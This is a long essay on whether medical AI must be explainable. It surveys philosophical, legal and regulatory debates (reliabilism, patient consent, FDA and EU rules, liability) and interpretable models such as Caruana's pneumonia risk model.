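- *Robustness analysis.* A tiny change in a patient's recorded weight should not double the dose.
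- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* Hospitals that have used the system, or similar ones, report what happened.
- *Expert knowledge.* Oncologists judge whether the inputs have any bearing on the right dose.

The last of these makes computational reliabilism stricter than a test of accuracy. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a program that scores people for criminality from photographs of their faces. The program might do well on a technical test, but it would still not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure does not reliably indicate criminality.

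None of the indicators requires anyone to follow the computation. Durán and Jongsma accept that such computations are opaque to humans, and say that their account "makes no attempts to solve" the problem. They think a solution is unnecessary, which is understandable, because even someone who could follow every step from the patient's record to the dose would still need results from patients to find out whether doses calculated this way are right. They allow that transparency could be a further safeguard, though not a sufficient one.

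Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, finds the account promising but too vague to apply, because it leaves open how accurate or robust a medical model has to be. According to Durán and Jongsma's formal definition, a reliable model is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one. If the old model was right 55 per cent of the time, a new one that is right 58 per cent of the time might qualify as reliable.

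The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several commentaries on their article. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of the arguments compelling but distinguished being justified in believing an output from being justified in acting on it. A doctor may be justified in believing that a dose would shrink a tumour and still be wrong to give it, for example because the patient has refused further treatment. In *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, Lang agreed that physicians need not understand the whole computation. He thought the gains could be considerable, citing Google's software for reading mammograms, which missed 9.4 per cent fewer cancers than US radiologists did. But he considered blind deference neither feasible nor responsible.

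In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma attribute the doubts about computational reliabilism partly to "a practice too deeply rooted in transparency". That may explain why some readers resisted the theory, but it does not answer Véliz and colleagues, whose point would stand even if everyone agreed that the outputs were reliable. However, as Lang acknowledges, the original proposal did leave room for the physician's expertise and the patient's wishes, so it never implied that a hospital should simply follow whatever the machine recommends.

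### Whether clinicians are opaque too

Nobody can follow what happens in a radiologist's brain when she recognises a collapsed lung. London makes the same point about clinical judgement in general. Doctors constantly adjust trial results for a patient's age, ethnicity or other illnesses. It may be unclear what information they use, and equally qualified colleagues might decide differently. London describes this as the work of a "neural network in the clinician's head". If hospitals accept such judgements from people, demanding explanations only from AI looks like a double standard.

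London argues that doctors and neural networks are equally interpretable under either of two meanings of the word. "Interpretable" might mean that someone can give a rationale for the decision afterwards. Doctors can usually do this, and software can do it for a neural network's output, but in both cases the rationale may not be the real cause. Or it might mean that a person can work through every step that led to the decision, which isn't possible for large networks or for most human decisions.

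Adams denies that doctors' decisions and AI outputs are equally hard to explain. Even when a doctor cannot say why she did something, other people may be able to find out by looking at her training and her profession's norms. Suppose she orders a scan for every patient over 60 who has had a fall, and calls it instinct. Her colleagues may know that her teaching hospital drilled this rule into students after a series of missed fractures. Drawing on the philosopher Uwe Peters, Adams says that doctors absorb such norms as they gain expertise. Human choices also shape an AI system, for example when people label its training data, but they do not reliably connect its outputs to norms that anyone has examined. Looking at training and norms can explain habits that doctors share, but it is less helpful when people want an explanation because one doctor's decision was unusual.

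A simpler answer is that people can question a doctor. Suppose a consultant recommends a blood thinner, and a junior colleague asks whether he has seen last month's report of a bleeding ulcer. If he hasn't, he will probably withdraw the recommendation, and he needs no insight into his own brain to do so. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) holds that this kind of exchange requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and that whoever gives the reasons must be able to say accurately why the decision seemed right to that decision-maker. Black-box models do not meet these conditions, and neither do the methods for explaining them.

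The junior doctor could ask a model something like her question by entering the ulcer and running it again. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) recommends letting users do this. If the recommendation changes, she knows that the ulcer affects it. If it doesn't, she cannot tell whether the model gave the ulcer proper weight but rated the clot as more dangerous, or never learned that ulcers bleed. The consultant could tell her which was true of their own advice. A language model could also answer in words, but its answer might not describe what produced its advice.

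Even if the consultant misremembers how he reached his decision, his colleagues can judge whether the reasons he gives are good ones. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu compare this with an appeal in an American court, where the appeal judges ask whether the reasons in the judgment are sound and do not try to discover the trial judge's true motives. They want what philosophers call normative reasons, which justify the decision, rather than motivating ones.

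Babic, Cohen and Savulescu use the distinction to defend opaque models, arguing that people can give normative reasons for using a model, such as the way it distributes benefits and harms, without knowing how it works inside. They also argue that understanding is not enough for trust. They imagine a simple, fully transparent and otherwise fair program for allocating donor organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand this program, but nobody who does will trust it. The example also helps the other side, because people can see that the program does not deserve their trust by reading the rule about the car. A statistician studying the outcomes would have found the rule only if she had recorded what the patients drove.

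### How a required explanation could do harm

In 2021 Babic and colleagues argued that explanations are unnecessary and that regulators could even do harm by requiring them. They object to post hoc explanations. Typically, a second, simpler algorithm learns to imitate the outputs of the black-box model, and the doctor sees an explanation based on the imitation. The imitation is never perfect, since otherwise the hospital could use it in place of the original. Babic and colleagues think these explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the model works.

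Babic and colleagues expect several problems when a simpler model is used to imitate and explain a complex one. Changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation, for reasons even an expert could not give. Doctors, like other people, tend to turn fragments of information into a convincing story and then become too confident in it. An investigator trying to find out why a patient was harmed may rely on the simpler model and miss the real cause. And if regulators approve only models that a simpler one can imitate well, developers will have to avoid some complex models. Babic and colleagues think little would be lost where a model uses a few well-defined entries from a patient's record, but they fear a loss of accuracy with images and genetic sequences, which contain far more variables. Buijsman notes, however, that empirical studies have found no clear trade-off between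 accuracy and explainability.

Ghassemi and colleagues, also writing in 2021, make the related complaint that a heat map does not show why a region mattered. The doctor has to supply the reason herself, and she is likely to assume that the model relied on whatever she would have noticed. A map highlighting the edge of the lung may then reassure her when the model has actually responded to a chest drain, which doctors insert only after someone has found the pneumothorax. Holm (2023) discusses this problem as the interpretability gap in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that hospitals should rely instead on "thorough and rigorous validation" across many populations.

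Holm thinks an explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it helps people understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire. A simplified account of a black box might be useful in the same way. The comparison is good, but physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, for instance at very high pressure, while a doctor looking at a heat map generally can't tell when it is unreliable. Holm accepts that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of well-tested scientific models, but thinks they may in the future.

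The case against requiring explanations does not apply to models that are interpretable by design, and Babic and colleagues want such models for some purposes. They would accept some loss of accuracy when a hospital with too few dialysis machines uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one, so that everyone can see in advance how the hospital will choose. For diagnosing an irregular heartbeat, they would choose the more accurate black box.

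### Whether a test result carries over

When a drug lowers blood pressure in a well-run trial, doctors elsewhere usually expect it to do the same for similar patients. Human bodies do not change much from one hospital to the next. A model's output depends on the patient's body too, but also on the camera, the lighting, the way staff label records and the mix of people who come through the door. Grote makes this the main objection to London. A model may perform badly in another hospital in the same city, so a trial of a model supports less than a trial of a drug does. (He notes that philosophers also dispute how far drug trials carry over.)

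London asked for tests on several data sets and for reassessment as conditions change, so he can accept much of this, but the testing takes considerable work. The statistician found that the pneumothorax classifier detected 90 per cent of cases, but she tested it on only 100, so the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about six percentage points either way. On a ward where only 2 per cent of patients have a pneumothorax, she would need about 5,000 films to collect 100 cases, and she might have to start again when the hospital bought a new machine.

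Blackman and Veerapen reply that explanations would not solve the problem. They think models fail to carry over to new settings because of the quality of the model and its training data, which an open account of how developers built and tested it should reveal. A sensible explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere. He claims that opacity makes causes of failure, such as the mark on the X-ray, harder to find in advance. This is a reason for engineers and auditors to look inside a model, but it does not show that the doctor on the ward needs an explanation with every output.

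### The doctor and the model together

Holm asks what the doctor on the ward is responsible for. On what he calls the Validation View, proper testing is sufficient to justify using an output. On the Explanation View, the clinician must also have a post hoc explanation of it. Holm grants that testing alone may sometimes be enough, but he thinks clinicians need the means to decide whether evidence applies to the patient in front of them, weigh it against other evidence and defend the result. They also need to know what the patient values. A model may correctly predict that an operation offers a violinist the best chance of survival, but that prediction does not settle whether she should have it if it is likely to leave her without feeling in her left hand.

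This is a good argument against letting the output determine the decision. It is a weaker argument for explaining the output, because the missing premise is about the violinist, and explaining how the model works would not supply it. (Holm argues separately from the patient's right to share in decisions.) Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for explainability confuse using an opaque model with leaving the decision to it or relying on it alone.

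If a person makes the decision, the model's accuracy is not the accuracy of the result. Buijsman uses this point to answer the accuracy-first view. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes count, and considers how well the person and the machine do together. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, while those advised by a system that was 86 per cent accurate were right 53.9 per cent of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements. Trusting a system too much can also lead to worse decisions. Professional recruiters did worse with an 85 per cent accurate system than with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

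The physician from the earlier example shows how much accuracy could be lost when clinicians override the AI. Out of 1,000 patients, she is wrong on 150 and the AI is wrong on 50. They never err on the same patient, so they disagree on 200. Suppose she keeps her own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements, regardless of who is right. She will then reject the AI's correct answer for 108 patients and accept its wrong answer for 14. Her total of 122 errors is lower than her original 150 but still more than twice the AI's 50.

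Buijsman expects good explanations to help people judge when to follow a system, though he admits the common methods of explanation have shown little or no benefit in experiments. He adds that knowing the reasons for decisions helps people correct a procedure over time. A patient who thinks a decision rests on faulty reasoning cannot identify the fault without knowing the reasoning, and developers can repair a system more precisely if they know why it failed.

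His criticism is a bigger problem for regulators who look only at a model's accuracy than for London. As Grote acknowledges, London wanted trials that measure what happens to patients, and a trial in which doctors use the model measures the doctor and the model together. Babic and colleagues also tell regulators to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite all the problems with human users, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. But such a trial cannot show how easily people will correct the mistakes that appear later.

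Buijsman wants hospitals to avoid systems whose output is almost the decision itself, leaving a person merely to check it, but he does not conclude that they should give up opaque models. He wants them to prefer arrangements in which that person can explain the final decision without mentioning the model. A program that moves suspicious X-rays to the top of the radiologist's list might be acceptable, because she then reads each film and gives her own reasons for the diagnosis. But if the program puts a patient's film at the bottom, he may wait for hours, and the radiologist could not tell him why.

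## The view that clinicians and patients are owed reasons

The man whose X-ray the program put at the bottom of the list may accept that it sorts X-rays well on average and still think that someone should be able to tell him why he is waiting. Several philosophers would agree with him, because they hold that good medicine includes giving reasons and that a strong test record cannot simply replace those reasons.

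### A patient who asks why

Suppose a 72-year-old woman has cancer of the oesophagus, and her surgeon is inclined to operate. The hospital also has an opaque AI system that analyses patients' records and test results and has predicted outcomes better than the hospital's surgeons. The system recommends radiotherapy and chemotherapy without an operation. The patient asks why it recommends against surgery.

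The surgeon can answer part of the patient's question without knowing anything about the computation. Suppose the system forecasts that, of 100 patients like her, 72 would be alive one year after surgery and 50 after three years, compared with 78 and 40 without surgery. The developers set the system to recommend whichever option gives the better chance of surviving the first year, so it recommends against surgery. Once the surgeon explains this, the patient can see that the recommendation depends on a judgement about what matters, and that she should lean towards surgery if she cares more about being alive after three years.

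But she may also ask why her own chances with surgery are not better. Her brother had the same operation at 75 and is well. The surgeon does not know whether the reason is the tumour, her heart, or something she could change before the operation.

Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that this kind of ignorance prevents an informed choice. In patient-centred medicine, doctor and patient share information and deliberate together, with the doctor more a guide than an authority. Bjerring and Busch assume that opaque systems will eventually surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge. A doctor would then normally have a duty to adopt the system's verdict, just as a general practitioner defers to a specialist, but she could not explain her advice to the patient because she would not know the reasons behind it.

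Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary. A network calculates that she has a 92 per cent risk of an aggressive breast cancer from hundreds of variables, and no researcher can explain how these are connected with the disease. When she asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can say only that the system compared her with many other people and is usually right. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts far above chemotherapy or hormonal treatment. The doctor can tell Mary about the side effects of each. Mary would much prefer the hormonal treatment, but nobody can tell her why it scored so badly. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she lacks something she needs to choose rationally.

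They accept that some parts of patient-centred care remain possible when a system is opaque. Mary and her doctor can still discuss her values and choose another treatment if the recommendation conflicts with them. They also admit that the case is extreme and that many medical systems will be less opaque than Mary's.

Their answer to the comparison with unexplained drugs is less convincing. They say that some expert understands how most drugs and tests work. Even where nobody does, the doctor can describe the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in the trials and the size of the effect, whereas a network might have relied on a mix of education, distance to work, coffee drinking, hair colour and holidays in Italy. But their argument compares who took part in a drug trial with how a network uses Mary's record. A hospital can also find out who took part in the network's tests. The objection about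 the psychiatrist and her lithium patient is stronger, because the teacher's surgeon cannot say why the system chose radiotherapy for her.

An explanation might not help Mary much either. Bjerring and Busch note in a footnote that even if someone managed to interpret the network, the result might be a list of 1,237 variables with their values and connections, of doubtful use even to scientists. If so, Mary's problem is that she has no common basis with the network, and a right to an explanation would not solve that.

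Not every patient wants to know the reasons for a medical decision. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that people with cancer differ in how far they wish to take part in decisions. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of two citizens' juries, in which participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. This is some evidence about what the public would choose as a general policy, but it does not settle whether a hospital owes reasons to a patient who asks for them.

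### What clinicians could do with the reasons

Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability by arguing that it may lead to better treatment. London claims that a preference for simpler models is a lethal prejudice. They reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may be lethal too, because an accurate system does not help patients if doctors ignore it.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to keep rejecting a system's advice even after seeing it do well. According to Hatherley and colleagues, it is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the system make even a small mistake, and users who perceive the system as opaque. A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose surgeons working alone choose the better treatment for 80 patients in 100, an opaque system does so for 95, and a readable one for 90. If the surgeons adopt the opaque system's advice half the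 time, whether or not it is right, they choose correctly for 87.5 patients in 100 on average. If they adopt the readable system's advice nine times in ten, they choose correctly for 89.

With different numbers, the result could easily be reversed, and experiments are needed to test whether explanations make doctors follow good advice more often. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that less accurate systems will *sometimes* be better for patients. They accept that opaque systems could bring substantial benefits and do not want hospitals to reject them all. They add that accuracy is not always what clinicians want most. In one interview study, some pathologists thought a system should merely direct their attention to suspicious areas of a slide. One of them said it did not have to be very accurate, since the pathologist would interpret the area anyway.

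A doctor may also learn from the reasons. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who plans one treatment and finds that a transparent system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to carry a genetic predisposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. The patient would have done just as well if the doctor had deferred to an opaque system, but she has now learned something that may help later patients. In another case, she might find that the system had linked the ethnicity to the disease by mistake, and keep to her own plan. Lim and colleagues call this critical engagement, in which the doctor treats the system's reasons roughly as she would a colleague's, testing them and revising her own judgement where they hold up.

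The teacher's surgeon could use reasons in this way. Suppose he learns that her low level of albumin, a blood protein, counted heavily against surgery. Low albumin can be a sign of poor nutrition, which makes complications more likely, but an infection can also lower it for a while. He checks the date and finds that the hospital took the sample while she had pneumonia. He can repeat the test, and if albumin is still low, a dietitian may be able to help before the operation. He now has an answer for her and perhaps a way to improve her chances. He might have discovered albumin's effect by changing the entries one at a time and rerunning the system, but only if the software allowed it and he thought of trying albumin.

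Lim and colleagues also see a moral problem when a doctor disagrees with a very accurate opaque system. If she defers to it, they argue, she acts against her own judgement without knowing where that judgement went wrong, and so gives up some of her integrity. This seems to be the weakest part of their case. Doctors routinely accept laboratory results that surprise them, and if a doctor believes the system is right more often than she is, she acts on her own convictions when she follows it.

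Some reasons give a doctor nothing to engage with. Lim and colleagues discuss a case invented by Muralidharan and others, in which a system recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a patient called Hal. The explanation shows that the system gave great weight to the fact that Hal likes badminton. Lim and colleagues reply that developers should design better explanations and hospitals should train doctors to use them. They also suggest that badminton may stand for an active way of life, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what Hal values. But doctors usually regard fitness as a reason for chemotherapy, because fit patients tolerate it better. Lim and colleagues' reading of badminton is a guess about what the system was doing, and a doctor who adopted it would be supplying the reason herself, which is what critics of heat maps warn about.

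Muralidharan and others also imagine a language model that supplies plausible justifications for another system's recommendations, whether or not these match how the system reached them. Lim and colleagues compare it to a doctor who hires a gifted speaker to defend all her decisions, including the bad ones. They accept that a model that could tell good recommendations from bad ones would be valuable, but then the hospital might as well let that model make the recommendations. They prefer faithful explanations because these show reasoning that has already proved accurate. However, the tests show that the whole model is accurate, and an explanation shows only part of it, so the surgeon cannot infer that albumin alone would predict well.

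Lim and colleagues claim only that critical engagement gives hospitals a reason to prefer transparent systems. Hospitals must weigh that reason against any loss of accuracy, and it counts for less in an emergency, when doctors have little time to think. Lim and colleagues take no position on whether anyone can produce sufficiently faithful explanations of the best models. Because their claim is limited in these ways, Savulescu can hold it alongside the view he defends with Babic and Cohen, that a hospital can justify using a model whose workings nobody knows.

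### What public institutions owe

So far the teacher has only received advice. If the health service uses the system to decide who will be offered an operation, the service then has power over her. Many political philosophers, following John Rawls, believe that such power is legitimate only if those who hold it can justify it with *public reasons*, which people could accept whatever their religion or philosophy.

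The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that organisations should have a legal duty to be able to explain and justify any algorithmic decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. He answers the objection that human minds are opaque too by arguing that nobody relies on a single official's account of her own thinking. Courts, appeals and administrative reviews draw out the reasons for human decisions and correct them, but he sees no equivalent for opaque AI.

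Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, thinks existing institutions can give public reasons for using opaque AI, as they already do for lithium without an explanation of how it works. In a country such as Canada, a medical product may have to pass an ethics board, several stages of trials, a safety review and an assessment of its costs and benefits before it reaches patients. Professional guidelines and negligence law then govern how doctors use it. Da Silva admits that the reviews have faults and that some AI products escape them, but he would rather strengthen the reviews, for instance with regular outside audits, than ban products that pass them. He limits his conclusion to "at least lower risk" systems and does not object to using explanation methods in a review.

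Da Silva also considers rationing. He applies a widely used standard from Norman Daniels and James Sabin, which requires a rationing decision to be public, rest on grounds that those affected can accept as relevant, and be open to appeal, with rules to enforce these conditions. He believes a health service could meet this standard with an opaque system. That is plausible for the decision to adopt the system, which officials can defend with trial results. It is harder to see how the teacher would appeal against her own score, because she could submit new evidence about her health but would not know that the albumin result was the one to challenge. Da Silva's argument is therefore stronger for approving products than for refusing treatment to individuals.

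### A decision that rests on all the evidence

The surgeon could answer the teacher without mentioning how the system works. He could tell her what the scans show, how far the tumour has spread, how her heart performed under stress, and what the system forecasts, then explain how these bear on what she wants. In *Explaining decisions without explainability* (2024), McCradden, who works on AI ethics, and Stedman, a lawyer, think ethics and law demand an answer like this. They argue that a good clinical decision must advance the goals of care and be legally defensible, and that neither requires an explanation of each prediction.

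They argue, as reported in the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI*, that clinicians have always made reasonable judgements from all the evidence and resources available to them, in light of the patient's situation. They see an AI output as one more item of evidence, which doctors will need to compare with other sources for the foreseeable future because no system is right every time. Stedman worries that giving more weight to the output shifts attention away from the patient's wishes, culture and context. McCradden adds that heat maps and similar explanations may make clinicians less accurate when the system is wrong.

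This is a good account of most decisions. If the scans, the heart test and the system's output all count against surgery, the teacher has her reasons and loses little by not knowing the system's. The account helps the surgeon less when everything else favours surgery and only the system's output counts against it. He then has to decide how much weight to give the output, and an appeal to "all the evidence" does not settle that. If the output changes his mind, he can answer her question truthfully only by saying that he would have operated if the system had not advised against it. He can add how often the system has been right about patients whom surgeons wanted to operate on, if the hospital has kept a record. Otherwise he has little more to tell her than Mary's doctor had.

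### What the law of consent requires

The law of consent mostly supports McCradden and Stedman. In English law, a doctor must tell the patient about the nature, risks and benefits of a proposed treatment and about the alternatives, with emphasis on *material* risks, those that a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies these rules to AI. Patients need not understand the technical details, just as they need not understand how a drug acts on the body, but they are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment. If doctors know that a system performs worse for a group the patient belongs to, that may be a material risk they have to disclose. If nobody has tested the system on that group, Berz thinks the duty may not arise, because it covers known risks and not abstract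 uncertainty. This is awkward, because a hospital that never runs the test has less to disclose.

On this account, the surgeon must tell the teacher that an operation is an alternative, what its risks are, and probably that an AI system advised against it, but he need not tell her why the system advised against it. Da Silva notes that many jurisdictions also do not require doctors to disclose that they do not know how a treatment works, although he thinks doctors should disclose that an AI system is opaque.

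Quebec may require more. According to *The Right to Explanation in AI*, a physician whose diagnosis or treatment decision came exclusively from an automated system would probably have to tell the patient so under Law 5 and explain how the system reached it. The article describes such an explanation as nearly impossible for many neural networks. A surgeon who weighs the system's output against other evidence falls outside this description, because the decision does not come exclusively from the system.

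### Reviewable reasons in US device law

US federal law gives patients no general right to an explanation of a medical AI output. The idea that a clinician should be able to examine the reasons appears instead in the rule that determines which software counts as a medical device. Congress added the rule to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 2016. Decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

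- It does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables her to "independently review the basis" for them, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

The pneumothorax classifier fails the first condition because it analyses an image, and no explanation could change that. The teacher's system reads only records and test results, so its status may depend on the last condition.

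The statute does not define "basis". The FDA interprets the term in non-binding guidance, which it revised in January 2026. The agency looks for a plain-language description of the software's inputs, methods, underlying data and validation results. Much of this describes the model in general and would not have told the surgeon about the albumin. Under the revised guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That would be little help to the maker of the teacher's system, since surgery and radiotherapy are both reasonable options for her.

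A company whose software fails the test can still sell it as a medical device, usually by the substantial-equivalence route, but has to submit evidence about the product. Congress therefore lets companies avoid device regulation by providing reviewable reasons, but doesn't require those reasons as a condition of sale. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) found that both the FDA and the EU's device rules required explainability only vaguely, mostly as information about how developers had built and tested a model.

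### Explanation rights in the European Union

The EU has come closer to granting a right to an explanation. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is made, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and in 2020 Amann and colleagues described the question as still under debate.

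The Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, and neither would a detailed description of every step. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh each side's interests.

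For the teacher, such an answer might be that the system would have recommended surgery if her albumin had been normal. She can demand it under Article 15 only if the decision was solely automated, but her surgeon made it. However, the Court had ruled in an earlier case that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A hospital whose surgeons nearly always follow the system's recommendations might therefore come under Article 22. Both judgments were about credit, and it is uncertain how far they extend to medical advice.

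The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Berz describes this class as including medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, as most diagnostic AI tools do. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions covering accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. These duties concern the hospital and its staff. Berz reports a worry that the Act's transparency rules often leave out clinicians and patients.

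Article 86 gives the person affected a right to ask the organisation using a high-risk system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. But the article covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and medical devices are classed as high-risk through the EU's product safety laws instead. Most diagnostic and treatment software therefore falls outside it. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. So the teacher might have a claim under Article 86 if a public body used the system to decide whether she was entitled to treatment, but probably not if her surgeon used it for advice.

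An amending law that took effect in July 2026 also gave hospitals and makers more time to meet the Act's high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported that month that the law postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Who is liable

Suppose the surgeon follows the system's advice not to operate, the cancer spreads, and other surgeons say that an operation would probably have saved the patient. Or suppose he rejects the advice, operates, and she dies of complications. Her family might sue in either case.

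An English court would begin with *Bolam* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis. The court would therefore ask whether the doctor's choice was reasonable at the time, not whether it turned out badly. A doctor who follows official clinical guidelines has strong evidence that he acted reasonably, and one who departs from them needs to explain why.

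Berz argues that a doctor does not become negligent merely by rejecting the advice of a system that is right more often than the average physician. The legal test is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on, and a system with a good average may still perform poorly for a minority of patients. She thinks a duty to use or follow AI arises only if the institution has validated and endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information to judge its output. She separates the information a hospital needs before adopting a system from the help a doctor needs with each output. Under her proposal, opacity would protect the surgeon who rejected the advice, and part of the burden of justifying the system would move to those who designed and approved it. Both leading cases are much older than the technology, so she is arguing about how courts should extend them.

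A family bringing a claim must prove that the doctor's care fell below the required standard and that this caused the harm, which is difficult if nobody knows why the system advised as it did. Berz argues that existing case law allows courts to draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information under its control. A hospital would be wise to record what the system recommended and why the doctor accepted or rejected it.

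Ethicists disagree about what a careful doctor must know. Blackman and Veerapen record the position that a doctor who acts on a prediction without knowing the factors behind it may violate due diligence. Those who put accuracy first deny this. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, want interpretability to rank alongside empirical testing, partly because a model that makes high-risk decisions in place of a clinician raises legal questions that drugs do not. Da Silva thinks courts can manage without interpretability. For example, they could hold a doctor liable for using a system on patients for whom nobody had validated it, whether or not anyone understood how it worked.

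The doctor is the easiest person to blame, since she made the final decision. Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, warn that doctors may end up bearing the legal responsibility. In the United States, malpractice is mainly a matter of state law and depends on what a reasonable doctor would have done. As long as few doctors use a system, one who departs from normal practice to follow its recommendation is probably at greater legal risk than one who ignores it. That could reverse if the system becomes part of normal practice.

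The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but later withdrew it, so negligence remains a matter for each member state. According to Berz, the proposal wrongly treated clinicians who act on AI advice as raising no special difficulty. A separate directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software. It allows a court to presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A family suing the maker of an opaque system might benefit from this presumption, but it does not apply to a negligence claim against the surgeon.

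## The view that shared terms can be built in or recovered

Laws and professional rules can establish who is responsible for an opaque system, but the surgeon cannot learn from them what counted against his patient. Many computer scientists think better engineering could show him. Some build models from terms clinicians already use, so that the shared terms exist from the start, as they did with MYCIN. Others start with an existing opaque model and try to recover terms a clinician can follow.

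### A model made of graphs

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers decided against using them on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method that multiplies each finding by a weight and adds up the results.

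Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained the decision in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A program that learned readable rules from the same project's data had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern arose because patients with asthma had received intensive care and, Caruana adds in *Transparent ML* (2017), because people with asthma tend to seek help sooner. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as leaving asthma out of the data, but they worried about similar faults that nobody had found. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

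Caruana and colleagues then built a model that people could read and that was about as accurate as the networks. For each finding, the training program fits a curve that converts the patient's value into points of risk. It can also fit a surface for a pair of findings that matter in combination. The model adds up the points:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, each f with a single subscript is the curve for one finding, and f₁₂ is the surface for a pair of findings. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

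The baseline in the pneumonia model is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10 per cent. Being 86 adds about 0.35 points, and a very low diastolic blood pressure can add 1 point. If nothing else about the patient raises or lowers the risk, the total is −0.85, or a risk of 30 per cent. A doctor can check every step and see how much each finding contributed.

The data covered 14,199 patients, each described by 46 findings, and 1,542 of them died. The final model had 46 terms for single findings and ten for pairs of findings. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. On patients held back from training, their model scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods. The networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data,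 so the readable model roughly matched them.

The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, as the old rule had. Caruana and colleagues could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it.

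London replied that such scores correctly predict who will die under standard care. In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) partly agrees. He considers the unrepaired model good for a health insurer but not for deciding how to treat patients. He also points out that a model scores better on past records if it learns these patterns. Repairing the asthma graph would probably make the model slightly less accurate on such records. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could reveal the danger, but only after the model had sent some patients with asthma home.

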